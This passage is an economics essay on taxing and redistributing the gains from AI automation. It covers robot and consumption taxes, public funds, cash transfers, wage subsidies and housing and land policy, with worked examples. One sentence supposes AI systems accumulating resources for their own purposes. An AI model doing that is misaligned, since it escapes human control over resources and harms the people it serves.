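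The 5% figure is probably a better guide to current law than the 10% of the 2010s. The Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* explains that the 2017 reform permanently cut the corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%. Some of the reform's other provisions were temporary. Congress restored the immediate deduction for equipment and other shorter-lived assets in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). The deduction is now permanent for property that firms acquired after 19 January 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *From TCJA to OBBBA*.

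Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. They find that people supply labour and capital about equally readily, but they favour a lower rate on labour because flaws in the labour market already hold employment below its best level. Moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to these would raise employment by 4.0% and labour's share of income by 0.78 percentage points. Households would gain modestly, by the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption, because people give up free time when they work more.

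If a government can't change those rates, Acemoglu and colleagues recommend an extra tax on machines that take over tasks people do almost as cheaply. They call this kind of automation "so-so" because it displaces workers without saving much. Under their preferred tax of 10.15%, firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. The tax would raise employment by 1.14% and the labour share by 1.93 percentage points.

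Under the proposal, the machine in the example would have to cost less than $10.33 an hour to replace a worker who costs $11.50. A $10 machine would still replace the worker unless the worker's cost also fell slightly, and a $2 machine would replace the worker either way. The proposal targets only automation that saves employers little money, which may be a small part of what AI does.

The American technology think tank ITIF (2020) objected that higher taxes on machinery would lower wage growth, because workers need better equipment to become more productive. Studies that Acemoglu and colleagues cite give this objection some support. One compared American counties where firms gained more from faster tax depreciation with counties where they gained less. Investment rose by 3.3% and employment by 2% in the first group relative to the second, but wages did not change. Tax breaks for machines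 seem to have raised employment in those places, though some of the jobs may have moved there from elsewhere.

### When a robot tax is worth its cost

A robot tax can also protect the pay of people who are too old to change occupation. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, study an economy in which robots replace routine workers and young people choose what work to train for. They find that a government should tax robots while the existing routine workers, who can no longer switch, are still working. Once those workers retire, the best robot tax is zero.

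A tax on robots slows the fall in routine workers' pay. This supplements income tax, which can redistribute only so much before high earners start to work less. But the robot tax also makes production more expensive, and if it lasted, it would encourage young people to train for jobs that robots can do more cheaply.

AI may reverse which workers need protection. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when people in cognitive jobs start to consider manual ones. An accountant considering retraining as a plumber would be a sign that this point is near.

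A tax could also change what inventors work on. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, describe earlier research in which taxing technology that displaces labour encourages firms to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. The tax stops working this way once human labour has lost most of its value. Governments could still steer research towards making necessities cheaper, which would lower the price of the basket whatever happened to wages.

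A robot tax needs a definition of a robot. A dishwasher, a spreadsheet and a self-driving lorry all replace human work, and a firm could redesign or relabel its equipment to avoid the tax. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that AI is even harder to tax because it is intangible, easy to move between countries and part of many services.

The effect of an automation tax also depends on how the revenue is used. In Bayraktar's model, some of it is lost to administration and political bargaining, and households receive the rest. A government can divide this remainder equally, in proportion to income, or in favour of poorer households. American data place the current economy near the boundary between the model's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios, so the model does not clearly show whether slowing automation would help.

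### How a consumption tax takes back part of the price fall

If automation lowers the labour share far enough, taxes on work can't pay for government at any rate. Korinek and Lockwood give a formula for the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output:

maximum revenue = labour share / (1 + ε × labour share)

Here ε measures how strongly people reduce their hours when the tax rises. If ε is 0.5, the maximum revenue from a labour tax is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but 9.5% when it is 10%. American taxes now raise about 25% of GDP. Once the labour share fell below about 29%, no labour tax could raise that share of GDP. The government would not necessarily have less money, though, because 9.5% of an economy five times as large is more than 25% of today's economy.

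Korinek and Lockwood therefore want governments to rely mainly on consumption taxes as human labour loses importance. They show that a constant consumption tax at rate t has the same effect as a tax of

t / (1 + t)

on wages, combined with a one-off tax at that rate on the wealth people already own. A 33% consumption tax, for example, takes 25% of what a worker's pay can buy. This is why the tenant in the table costs the employer $11.50 under either tax. Removing the labour tax raises take-home pay, but the consumption tax raises the price of the basket from $1,380 to $1,840.

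The advantage for workers is that other people pay the consumption tax too. Suppose wages pay for half of all consumption, and dividends and rents pay for the rest. A consumption tax could raise as much as the 25% labour tax while taking only 12.5% of everyone's purchasing power. The tenant's cost to an employer would then fall from $11.50 to $9.86.

A consumption tax would give the government part of the gain from cheap goods. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the rate would have to be about 37.5% to replace all American taxes. At that rate, goods that had fallen from $1,800 a month to $180 would cost about $248. If the tax also covered rent, the whole basket would cost about $1,900, so automation would have cut the cost of living by 37% instead of 54%.

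An exemption for rent would help this tenant a great deal, because rent is now 87% of the basket. But it would shrink the tax base, and the government would have to charge a higher rate on everything else.

Consumption taxes usually take a larger share of income from poor households because they save less of it. Korinek and Lockwood would return the revenue as an equal payment to everyone. Suppose one household spends $1,380 a month before tax and another spends $13,800. At a tax rate of 33%, they pay $460 and $4,600. If the government splits the revenue equally, each receives $2,530, and the poorer household ends up $2,070 better off. The outcome for the poor therefore depends more on the payment than on the tax.

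### Why capital taxes might come later

Korinek and Lockwood object to taxing the ordinary return to saving, even though the income from automation goes to capital. They argue that such a tax discourages investment, and does so more the longer people save. At 5% interest, $100 grows to $432 in 30 years. A 30% tax on each year's interest cuts that to $281, or 35% less, while the loss after one year is only 1.4%. A constant consumption tax takes the same share whenever people spend their money, so it gives them no reason to save less.

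In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can replace any capital income tax with a higher consumption tax and leave everyone at least as well off. That result assumes that people can borrow freely and that their skills don't change over time, which poorly describes workers whose skills AI makes less valuable. Korinek and Lockwood also accept that evasion and untaxed work at home limit how high a consumption tax can be. Once it reaches that limit, some tax on capital becomes worthwhile. They would tax monopoly profits at any stage, because a firm that earns more than it needs to stay in business has no reason to produce less when part of the excess is taxed.

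Consumption taxes would fail in an economy where people consumed very little of what AI systems produced. This could happen if a few owners already had everything they wanted and reinvested the rest, or if AI systems accumulated resources for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood would then tax AI capital directly.

The paper compares setting the tax rate to deciding how much fruit to take from a growing tree. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to produce income later. In the simplest version of the model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the AI's capital grows from 100 to 120 in a year, people receive 4.8 and the remaining 115.2 keeps growing. If people care more about steady consumption over time, the same growth justifies a rate of about 11%, because they want to enjoy some of their future wealth early.

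Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to taxes on AI. Before AI capital dominates the economy, they would tax tokens, the units of text that AI models process, only when households buy AI services for themselves. A token tax on businesses would raise the cost of making other things, and a tax on compute or robots would discourage investment in them.

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) put more weight on capital taxes from the start. They expect AI software to become so plentiful that it earns a shrinking share of income, while the chips and robots it runs on stay scarce. Revenue from a token tax would then shrink relative to the economy, while a tax on hardware would raise more. However, their framework leaves out how taxes affect saving, so it can't show whether the extra redistribution would be worth the lost investment.

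Both proposals have the problem that owners can move capital abroad. Growiec and colleagues mention an AI Futures Project plan for governments to auction permits to build compute and robots and share the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Firms would pay before they built anything, which makes the charge harder to avoid, but the plan works only if countries agree to limit the total amount they permit.

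### Whether AI's winners can compensate its losers

A government could try to tax the people who gain most from AI and pay the workers it displaces. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* calculates how high that tax would have to be. Suppose half of all workers do jobs that AI can do, and the other half can either build AI or do other work. Both groups earn $30 an hour before firms adopt AI. The table applies the paper's formulas to its simplest case, in which AI suppliers compete and only the second group builds AI. Pay is in constant prices.

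| AI productivity, compared with when firms first use it | 1 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of replaceable workers | $30 | $20 | $15 | $10 | $7.50 |
| Pay of workers who can build AI | $30 | $45 | $60 | $90 | $120 |
| Tax on the second group that keeps the first at $30 | 0% | 22% | 25% | 22% | 19% |
| Tax that gives both groups the same pay | 0% | 28% | 38% | 44% | 47% |

Keeping replaceable workers at their old standard of living eventually gets easier, because taxable incomes grow faster than the losses. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising, but the second group is still better off than before AI in every case. At a productivity of 16, an equal split would leave both groups with about $64, more than twice what they started with.

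A tax on AI companies' profits may not raise enough at first to cover replaceable workers' losses. In the same example with a single AI supplier, profits exceed those losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first used it. When AI is four times as productive, each replaceable worker has lost about $9 an hour, but the supplier makes a profit of only about $7 for each hour they work. When AI is nine times as productive, the loss is about $14 and the profit about $18.

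Profits start small because the AI supplier begins with few sales and a thin margin. Pay falls sooner because all replaceable workers compete with the price of AI, even those who keep their jobs. Until profits catch up, the government also has to tax other incomes that AI has raised, such as engineers' pay or the returns to owners of chips, energy and land.

If the government instead capped the price of AI at the competitive level, output would be higher than under a monopoly, and the workers who build AI would keep more after the losers were compensated.

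These results assume that nobody works less or moves abroad when taxes rise, which is hard to believe at 47%. They do show that the gains are large enough to compensate the losers, at least in an economy like this one. They don't show whether a government would collect the money and pay it out.

### Cash and the pay people will accept

Like any other income, unconditional cash lowers the pay a person needs but may raise the lowest pay they will accept. If the tenant received $1,140 a month of this cash, they would need to take home only $1.50 an hour, so they could match the $2 machine, but they would also have less reason to take the job.

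The OpenResearch cash trial offers evidence on the second effect. It followed 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois (Vivalt et al., 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Of these, 1,000 were chosen by lottery to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month for comparison.

Recipients of the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share with a job or looking for one was 2 percentage points lower. Their income from other sources was about $1,500 a year lower. The larger payment gave them an extra $11,400 a year, so their other income was about 13 cents lower for each extra dollar.

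Vivalt and colleagues found no significant improvement in the quality of people's jobs. Job quality should have improved if people had used the money mainly to hold out for better offers, so the cash seems to have paid for more free time rather than a successful search for higher pay.

These effects are fairly small, and Growiec and colleagues report that basic income trials elsewhere have also generally found limited effects on work, along with improved well-being. But no country has permanently introduced a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Trials can't show what would happen if every worker in a town received the money, since a few thousand people can't noticeably change the wages employers have to pay.

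In the town with 100 workers and a $30 wage, cash payments that raised everyone's reservation wage by $6 would reduce employment to 85 and raise the wage to $33. Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, count this as a benefit, because workers who can afford to refuse a job can also ask for better conditions. This benefit depends on employers having no alternative to those workers. If a machine can do the work for $20, the wage can't rise to $33, and people who want more than $20 stop working.

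### Who keeps a wage subsidy

A wage subsidy pays people only if they work, so it encourages them to take jobs that unconditional cash payments might lead them to refuse. Employers can keep part of the subsidy by lowering pay. How workers and employers share it is an example of incidence, which means who bears a tax or keeps a subsidy once prices and wages have adjusted.

Suppose the town pays each worker a subsidy of $6 an hour. More people want jobs, employment rises to 115, and employers cut the wage from $30 to $27. Workers receive $33 including the subsidy, so they keep half of it. In general,

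employers' share of the subsidy = b / (b + c)

where b is the drop in a worker's value to employers with each extra worker, and c is the rise in the reservation wage. Both are 20 cents here.

In *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, Rothstein (2010) estimated this effect for the Earned Income Tax Credit, the main American subsidy for low-paid workers. In his preferred simulation, each dollar of the credit raises workers' after-tax incomes by 73 cents, so employers capture at least 27 cents through lower wages. The credit also lowers wages for workers who don't qualify for it, because they compete with those who do.

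Rothstein compared the credit with a negative income tax, which pays people with little or no income whether or not they work. In his simulations, each dollar spent on the negative income tax raises after-tax incomes by $1.39. Some people work less, so employers have to pay the others more. The simulations assume that employers can't readily switch to machines.

When a cheap machine can do the same job, workers may keep the whole subsidy. If the machine costs $2 an hour, employers will pay that wage to any number of people, so b is zero. A subsidy of $6.63 an hour then gives the tenant $8.63, assuming no tax on the wage. But the government spends $6.63 an hour on work that a machine would do for $2. For 160 hours a month, the subsidy comes to $1,060, which the government could give the tenant in cash without requiring the work.

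### Food, shelter or money

Governments can also provide necessities directly. Economists usually prefer cash, because the recipient can buy the same goods or choose something they want more. Song shows that cash is at least as good for the recipient as goods that cost the government the same amount, unless people make poor choices or their choices affect others.

Giving people goods costs less than giving them cash if the aim is to guarantee that everyone consumes a certain amount. Suppose a family buys $100 less food a month than the government considers necessary, and it spends a quarter of any extra income on food. The government can close the gap with $100 of food that the family can't resell, or with $400 in cash. The family would prefer the cash, but a government that cares only about nutrition could close the gap for four such families with the same money.

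Automation weakens the case for direct provision, since food that costs a tenth as much takes less money to guarantee, whether people receive the food itself or cash to buy it. Goods that stay expensive are still hard to guarantee. Song shows that a transfer raises the price of a good in fixed supply if recipients spend more of the money on it than taxpayers would have. Poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on housing, so part of any cash payment may go to landlords through higher rents.

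### Funds that pay dividends

A government could hold shares in AI companies through a public fund and pay the dividends to everyone, instead of taxing the owners of machines every year. Korinek and Lockwood see this as insurance. If AI progress stalls, the dividends stay small, but people keep their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the fund's income grows while wages and the tax revenue from them shrink.

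A government fund earning a 4% return would need $31.8 trillion to pay 100 million adults enough to live on, at $1,060 a month each. That is more than the $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds that the richest 1% of American households held in late 2025. If returns rose to 25%, as they might in a fully automated economy, about $5.1 trillion would be enough. The government would have to buy the shares before investors expected such returns, because share prices would then rise to reflect them.

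Governments could also acquire shares through taxation. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes Bearer-Friend and Polcz's proposal that companies developing generative AI pay some of their tax in shares. Growiec and colleagues discuss a similar plan by Garman, in which large firms would give part of their stock to a public fund that issues equal "supershares" to everyone. Firms might contribute in proportion to their domestic sales, so that moving their headquarters abroad would not help them avoid contributing. Either plan would take something from existing shareholders, whereas buying shares on the market might seem costless.

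Growiec and colleagues call this kind of equal ownership universal basic capital. They think people should not be able to sell their holdings, since poor households would probably sell first and ownership would become concentrated again. But this restriction would prevent a family in an emergency from using its largest asset.

A basic income that the government pays for with a capital tax could give households the same money as a public fund. But private owners would still control the capital, and they would have a reason to move it abroad or lobby for smaller payments. With a fund, people's incomes rise automatically with the value of capital. A fund is also open to political pressure, because ministers might spend its assets or use its shareholder votes to favour particular firms.

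### Rules fixed in money

Some policies would change in real value even if governments left them unchanged. Suppose the legal minimum wage is $15 an hour and the price of the tenant's basket falls from $3,000 a month to $1,380. A month of full-time work at the minimum wage would then buy 1.7 baskets instead of 0.8. The standard of living of anyone who kept a minimum-wage job would more than double.

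Someone whose work is worth only $10 an hour to an employer could now live on that wage because goods have become cheaper, but the minimum wage makes it illegal to hire them at that rate. The minimum could fall to $6.90 and still buy as much as it originally did. The argument that cheaper living keeps people employable therefore depends on governments cutting the minimum wage in dollar terms. Voters may see such a cut as an attack on the poor, even if it leaves the poor able to buy as much as before.

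If central banks keep average prices rising by 2% a year, a fixed $15 minimum wage loses about 18% of its purchasing power in ten years, even if automation makes many individual goods cheaper. Whether the minimum becomes stricter or looser therefore depends more on monetary policy than on automation.

Benefits linked to prices would fall with them. If everything except shelter became 90% cheaper, a $1,000 payment that followed the price of this tenant's basket would drop to $460 and buy as much as before. But official indexes follow the average household, which spends a smaller share of its budget on housing. The average American basket would cost 58% less, so an indexed payment would drop to about $417. Benefits for tenants like this one would then buy about 9% less than before.

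Linking benefits to prices also affects what pay people will accept. The job seeker who held out for $3,500 a month while receiving $2,000 in benefits would find a $3,000 job far more attractive if her benefits halved along with prices. Price-linked benefits could therefore make the cheap-living argument hold, because falling prices would lower reservation wages.

Transfers that rise only with prices would leave recipients further behind everyone else as real incomes grow. Suppose a basic income starts at 20% of average income and then follows prices. If average real income doubles, the payment still buys the same goods but is worth 10% of average income. Growiec and colleagues suggest linking basic income to total output or capital instead, so that recipients share in the growth.

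### Whether to phase out work

If a person's hour of work produces only $2 and the economy can easily afford to support them, it is not obvious why they should work at all. Korinek and Juelfs argue that society should then phase out work, starting with people whose productivity and job satisfaction are low.

Suppose everyone values an hour of free time at $10. A clerk who produces $2 an hour leaves society $8 worse off for each hour worked, while a nurse who produces $50 an hour leaves it $40 better off. As automation raises incomes, people can buy more and value their free time more, so fewer jobs are worth doing. Once even the nurse produces less in an hour than an hour of free time is worth, nobody needs to work for the sake of output.

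Many current welfare systems require people with low earning power to look for work. Korinek and Juelfs would drop those conditions. They would direct benefits to the people who need them most as long as wages still matter, and move to a basic income for everyone once most people needed support.

The ideal division of work assumes a planner who can give everyone the same income and still have nurses go to work. A real government has to leave nurses with more income than people who don't work, or the nurses may stay at home too. This limits how generous transfers can be as long as some human work remains essential.

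Other people object that, besides income, a job can give someone a routine, friends, an identity and a sense of being needed. Korinek and Juelfs accept that some people value these benefits so highly that no payment could compensate for losing them. In their model, those people should keep working even if they produce nothing of value. An unconditional basic income would let them do so, though unpaid work may not feel the same to someone who wants an employer to need them.

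The number of people who feel this way is uncertain. Korinek and Juelfs cite a 2022 Gallup survey in which about 85% of employees worldwide and 65% in the United States were not engaged in their work. They take this to mean that most people would give up their work in exchange for less than their wage. The survey is weak evidence for that, because someone can be bored by a job and still miss the routine and the colleagues when it ends.

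Work can also benefit other people. Employment may make a society more stable, and a workplace where half the staff have left is less sociable for the rest. Korinek and Juelfs would subsidise work in such cases, by

subsidy per hour = benefit to others + benefit the worker overlooks

If an hour of someone's work is worth $3 to others and gives the worker $1 worth of structure that they fail to appreciate, the right subsidy is $4 an hour. If the total is negative, the right policy is a tax, as it might be for people who crowd the roads or work long hours mainly to outrank their colleagues.

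Korinek and Juelfs conjecture that society will find better ways to provide friendship, purpose and stability in the long run, such as clubs, education or voluntary work. But a club would not replace the bargaining power that workers have while employers and governments need them.

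## How housing, land and energy policy change the result

The tenant who competes with a machine that costs $2 an hour needs $1,060 a month on top of what work can pay. Rent makes up $1,200 of the tenant's $1,380 monthly basket, so a government could also help by making homes cheaper. If rent halved, the tenant would need only $460 a month. A public fund earning 4% a year would then need $13.8 trillion, instead of $31.8 trillion, to pay this to 100 million adults.

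Housing costs matter more once other things are cheap. Before automation, halving the rent would have cut the lowest wage this tenant could live on by 20%, from $18.75 an hour to $15. After everything else has become 90% cheaper, halving the rent would cut that wage by 43%, from $8.63 to $4.88. Making everything else free would cut it only from $8.63 to $7.50.

### More homes or higher rents

Households that spend less on food and clothes can spend more on housing. Whether they get more homes or just pay higher rents depends on how readily builders respond. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which the number of homes grows when rents rise by 1%. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which people cut back on housing when that happens. If people want g% more housing at current rents, then roughly

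rise in rents = g / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

rise in homes = supply elasticity × rise in rents

The same two elasticities determine who gains from a subsidy that pays part of tenants' rent. Landlords' share of the subsidy is the demand elasticity divided by the sum of the two. The table assumes that people want 20% more housing and that the demand elasticity is 0.5.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in rents | Rise in the number of homes | Landlords' share of a rent subsidy |
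|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 16% | 20% |

Planning rules lower the supply elasticity when they limit height, require large plots or parking spaces, or delay permits. Austin, Texas, has cut the minimum plot size for a house from 5,750 square feet to 1,800, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Austin’s Surge of New Housing Construction Drove Down Rents* (2026). The city also used to restrict the height of buildings within 540 feet of single-family homes, and now does so only within 75 feet.

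### What cheaper construction can do

Robots may make buildings cheaper, but they can't make more land in the middle of a city. Putting more homes on each plot lowers the land cost per home. If a plot costs $600,000 and each home costs $200,000 to build, a single home on the plot costs $800,000 in total, while two homes cost $500,000 each.

| Cost of each home | One home on the plot | Six homes on the plot |
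|---|---|---|
| At today's building costs | $800,000 | $300,000 |
| With building costs 90% lower | $620,000 | $120,000 |

Robots cut the cost of a home by 23% if the rules allow only one home on the plot, and by 60% if they allow six.

The table assumes the plot still costs $600,000. If a city allows six homes on just one plot, and homes nearby still sell for $800,000, builders will bid up to $3.6 million for it. The landowner gets the whole gain and buyers save nothing. If robots then make building 90% cheaper, the highest bid rises to $4.68 million, so the landowner gets that saving too. But when thousands of owners can each build six homes, they have to compete for buyers.

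This may help explain why small reforms often disappoint. *Can zoning reform increase housing construction?* (Greenaway-McGrevy, 2025) reviews studies of "upzoning" (allowing taller or denser buildings). Upzoning near public transport in Chicago produced no extra construction, and builders in New York responded slowly to a series of local changes. In Zurich, allowing 10% more housing led to only 1.2% more housing after five years.

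### Auckland's reform and its critics

In 2016, Auckland, New Zealand, allowed denser housing on about three quarters of its residential land. The number of homes granted building permits each year rose from about 9,200 in 2015 to 21,000 in 2022.

Some of those homes would have been built without the reform. To estimate how many, Greenaway-McGrevy compared Auckland with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other parts of New Zealand where permits had followed a similar path before the reform. By 2021 Auckland was issuing 12.2 permits a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 5.9 in the synthetic control. Over seven years, the gap added up to 52,200 of the city's 112,300 permits. When he repeated the test on 50 other areas as if each had carried out the reform, none diverged from its synthetic control as sharply as Auckland did.

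Greenaway-McGrevy and So (2024), in *Can Zoning Reform Reduce Housing Costs?*, applied the same method to rents adjusted for housing quality. They estimate that six years after the reform, rents would have been about 28% higher without it, so actual rents were about 22% lower than they would have been. A 22% fall would cut the tenant's $1,200 rent to about $940. Even a 15% fall would save $180 a month, as much as the tenant would save if everything except housing were free.

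The economists Cameron Murray and Tim Helm dispute that the reform did much. In Fresh Economic Thinking's *The Auckland myth*, they criticise a study by Greenaway-McGrevy and Phillips that compared upzoned areas with the rest of the city and attributed 21,808 permits over five years to the reform. That study left out permits from a separate programme that let developers build more densely if they included affordable homes. When Murray and Helm include those permits, the sudden change in 2016 disappears. They also object to the assumption that permits would have grown in a straight line without the reform. When they fit a curve instead, the estimate drops to about 4,500 permits.

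The missing permits are weak evidence against the reform. From 2013, the separate programme let Auckland developers build under a draft of the new rules, so part of the growth before 2016 was probably an early effect of upzoning. Donovan and Maltman (2024), in *Dispelling myths*, add that many of these permits were for areas the city never upzoned, and that the original finding still holds when the study includes them.

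The objection to the straight line is stronger, because construction goes through booms and slumps. But the synthetic control doesn't rely on one, since it compares Auckland with places that faced the same interest rates and national economy. Murray and Helm point to a similar boom in Wellington, which they say did not upzone. Donovan and Maltman exclude Wellington from their comparison, saying that zoning reforms affected it too. Helm has also called the later estimates "utterly implausible".

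Murray and Helm are right that not every permit adds a home, because builders often demolish an old house first. They calculate that since 2020 the number of homes has grown by 69 for every 100 permits. At that rate, 52,200 permits would add about 36,000 homes, or 7% of the number Auckland had in 2016.

An increase of 7% in the number of homes would lower rents by 22% only if the demand elasticity were as low as about 0.3. At 0.5, rents would fall by about 13%. Mense (2023), in *Secondary Housing Supply*, used construction delays due to bad weather to estimate that building 1% more new homes lowers average rents by 0.2%. Auckland's reform raised permits by 87%, which at Mense's rate would lower rents by 12% to 17%, though weather delays can't really test so large a change. The reform probably lowered rents substantially, but 22% may be somewhat too high.

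### Falling rents in Austin and Minneapolis

Austin added 120,000 homes between 2015 and 2024, a 30% increase, compared with 9% nationally. Its median rent fell from $1,546 in December 2021 to $1,296 in January 2026, while the national median hardly changed. The Pew Charitable Trusts credits the city's reforms but doesn't estimate what would have happened without them. Austin's rents had risen by nearly 93% in the 2010s, which would have attracted builders under the old rules too.

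New homes can help people who never live in them, because when better-off tenants move into new buildings, their old apartments become available to others. In Austin's large apartment buildings, rents fell by 11.4% in older, cheaper apartments between 2023 and 2024, compared with 2.6% in the newest ones. Automation may also speed up permits. In 2025 Austin began testing an AI tool that checks planning applications within one business day, and the city expects it to halve review times.

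Low rents after a reform don't prove that the reform caused them. Minneapolis ended single-family zoning through its 2040 Plan, which was meant to make housing more affordable. Gu and Munro (2025), in *Zoning Reforms and Housing Affordability*, estimate that five years later rents were 17.5% to 34% lower than they would otherwise have been, but attribute the difference to weaker demand, not to new homes.

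The Minneapolis Fed reached a similar conclusion in *Unpacking supply and demand in rent trends since the Minneapolis 2040 Plan* (Hembre, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025), which found that rents kept climbing in other cities that built about as much as Minneapolis. In Minneapolis, 9.5% of rental homes stood empty in October 2020. Between 2020 and 2024, the city permitted only 225 homes in buildings with two to four units, which received most attention in the debate over the plan. Larger apartment buildings added 11,503 homes. The analysis doesn't capture the effects of the city's earlier efforts to encourage building, which many of the plan's policies built on.

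A comparison of many American cities casts doubt on how much planning rules matter. Louie, Mondragon and Wieland (2025), in *Supply Constraints Do Not Explain House Price and Quantity Growth*, found that between 2000 and 2020 the same income growth raised house prices and the number of homes as much in cities where rules and geography seemed to restrict building tightly as in cities where they did not. Real house prices rose faster in San Francisco than in Houston (2.4% a year against 1%), but so did income per person (2.2% against 0.83%). Louie and colleagues suggest that relaxing the rules may not make housing more affordable.

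Furth objected that a city's total income depends on how many homes it builds, because people can't earn money there if they can't live there. Louie and colleagues, in *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), reply that they get the same result with income per person. They also accept that standard measures of building restrictions could be mostly noise, in which case their comparison would be weak evidence of what the rules do. Auckland is a more direct test because the city changed its own rules. Automation might provide a much cheaper way to build, which Louie and colleagues agree would increase the number of homes and lower prices.

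### How much of a subsidy landlords keep

Rent subsidies for tenants can raise rents. AHURI, an Australian housing research institute, reviewed international studies and found strong evidence that part of these subsidies goes to landlords. It also found consistent evidence across the studies that landlords get a larger share where builders can't easily add homes.

Estimates of how much of a rent subsidy goes to landlords vary widely. In 1996 and 1997 Britain lowered the maximum subsidy for new claimants only. *The incidence of UK housing benefit* finds that new claimants received 10% to 15% less subsidy and paid 6% to 11% less rent, so landlords bore between 60% and two thirds of the cut. But when Britain reduced the entitlements of about a million households, tenants bore about 90% of the cut in the short run, according to *The curious incidence of rent subsidies* (2019).

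*The Incidence of Rent Subsidies* (Eerola, Lyytikäinen and colleagues) found that large increases in housing allowances in Finland had little or no effect on the rents of the affected homes relative to others. That comparison would miss a rise in rents across the whole market.

The design of a housing subsidy also affects who benefits from it. American voucher holders pay a fraction of their income towards rent, and the government pays the rest up to a ceiling, so they save nothing by choosing a cheaper flat below the ceiling, and landlords can charge more without losing them. *How Do Changes in Housing Voucher Design Affect Rent and Neighborhood Quality?* (Collinson and Ganong, 2018) found that raising the ceiling across a whole metropolitan area mainly benefited landlords. Each dollar added to the ceiling raised rents by 41 to 47 cents, according to NLIHC's *Small Area FMRs Improve Housing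 and Neighborhood Quality for Voucher Holders*. When the ceiling instead followed rents in each neighbourhood, voucher holders moved to places with less crime and poverty.

People who receive cash keep whatever they save by choosing a cheaper flat, so they have more reason to look for one. But part of the cash can still go to landlords. If the number of homes is fixed, Song's model implies

rise in total rents = money transferred × (r − t) / (1 − h)

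where r, t and h are the shares of an extra dollar that recipients, taxpayers and landlords spend on housing. Suppose recipients spend 40% and the other two groups 30%, roughly what the poorest and richest American households spend on average. Moving $1,000 from taxpayers to recipients first adds $100 to spending on housing. Landlords receive that money and spend part of it on housing for themselves, which pushes rents up further, until the total increase reaches $143. Tenants who received no cash have to pay the higher rents too.

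Governments can avoid this problem by building homes instead of helping people compete for existing ones. Zoning affects public builders as well as private ones. Greenaway-McGrevy (2024) reports in *Zoning Reform and State-Developed Housing in Auckland* that the state's share of new homes rose from 3.1% to 9.9% after the city's zoning reform, because denser building requires less land per home.

### Taxing the value of land

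A land value tax is a yearly charge based on what a plot would be worth with nothing built on it. The American writer Henry George made the idea famous in *Progress and Poverty* (1879).

Suppose a plot earns $10,000 a year in rent and the government takes $8,000. The owner can't produce less land, and can't charge more because $10,000 was already the most anyone would pay. Ricardo concluded that a tax on rent falls entirely on landlords.

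A tax on buildings can raise rents by discouraging construction. An investor who wants 5% a year from a $200,000 building needs $10,000 a year in rent after other costs. A yearly tax of 2% of the building's value raises that to $14,000. If tenants won't pay that much, investors build less until homes are scarce enough for rents to rise.

A land value tax lowers the price of land, because buyers subtract future tax bills from what they offer:

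price of land = yearly rent / (interest rate + tax rate)

At 5% interest, a plot of land that earns $10,000 a year is worth $200,000 without a land tax. A yearly tax of 5% of the plot's price lowers that price to $100,000 and raises $5,000 a year. A 20% tax lowers the price to $40,000 and raises $8,000 a year.

Tenants still pay the same rent under a tax on land rent, so they benefit mainly from how the government uses the revenue. In the example based on Barnett's land model, a tax of about 18% would raise enough to replace all the pay human workers lose. The tax would also recover some of the landowner's windfall when a city allows six homes on a plot that used to hold one.

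City land is difficult to value separately from the buildings on it because bare plots are seldom sold. If a plot earns $10,000 in rent but an assessor estimates $13,000, an 80% tax on rent would come to $10,400, more than the land earns. The owner might then abandon it. A lower tax rate would allow for larger overestimates before the tax exceeded the actual rent.

The tax would also impose a large loss on people who own land when it begins. Suppose a family has a $300,000 mortgage on a $400,000 house, and land makes up half of the house's value. If the tax cuts the price of the land by 80%, the house is worth $240,000, less than the family owes. Later buyers avoid this loss because they pay the lower price. Governments could reduce the loss by phasing the tax in or by taxing only future increases in rent, though the second option would still hurt current owners if today's prices already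 include increases that buyers expect.

A tax on land rent is a particular problem for owners with little income. In Song's model, collecting all land rent and sharing it equally has the same effect as dividing the land equally. The farmer who earned little but owned 80% of the land could use only 35% of it instead of half. A retired homeowner with a small pension could be in the same position. Letting such owners pay the tax when they sell or die would help, but homeowners as a group could still lobby powerfully against it.

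A land tax could not fund all government spending today. Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5% of the world's income. If so, an 80% tax on that share would raise 4% of income, far less than the 25% of GDP that American taxes raise now. Taxing urban land as well would raise more. The tax would become more important if automation made land rent a larger part of the economy.

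### Sharing land and power with data centres

AI companies may outbid households for land and electricity. Electricity is the more immediate concern, because a data centre can be built on cheap land far from a city but still needs a large supply of power.

Like rent, the price of electricity has a larger effect on the cost of living when other things are cheap. Electricity makes up about 2.5% of the average basket, or $75 of a $3,000 basket, so doubling its price would add about 2.5% to the cost of living. If rent and electricity prices stayed the same while everything else became 90% cheaper, the tenant's basket would cost about $1,450, and doubling the price of electricity would add about 5%.

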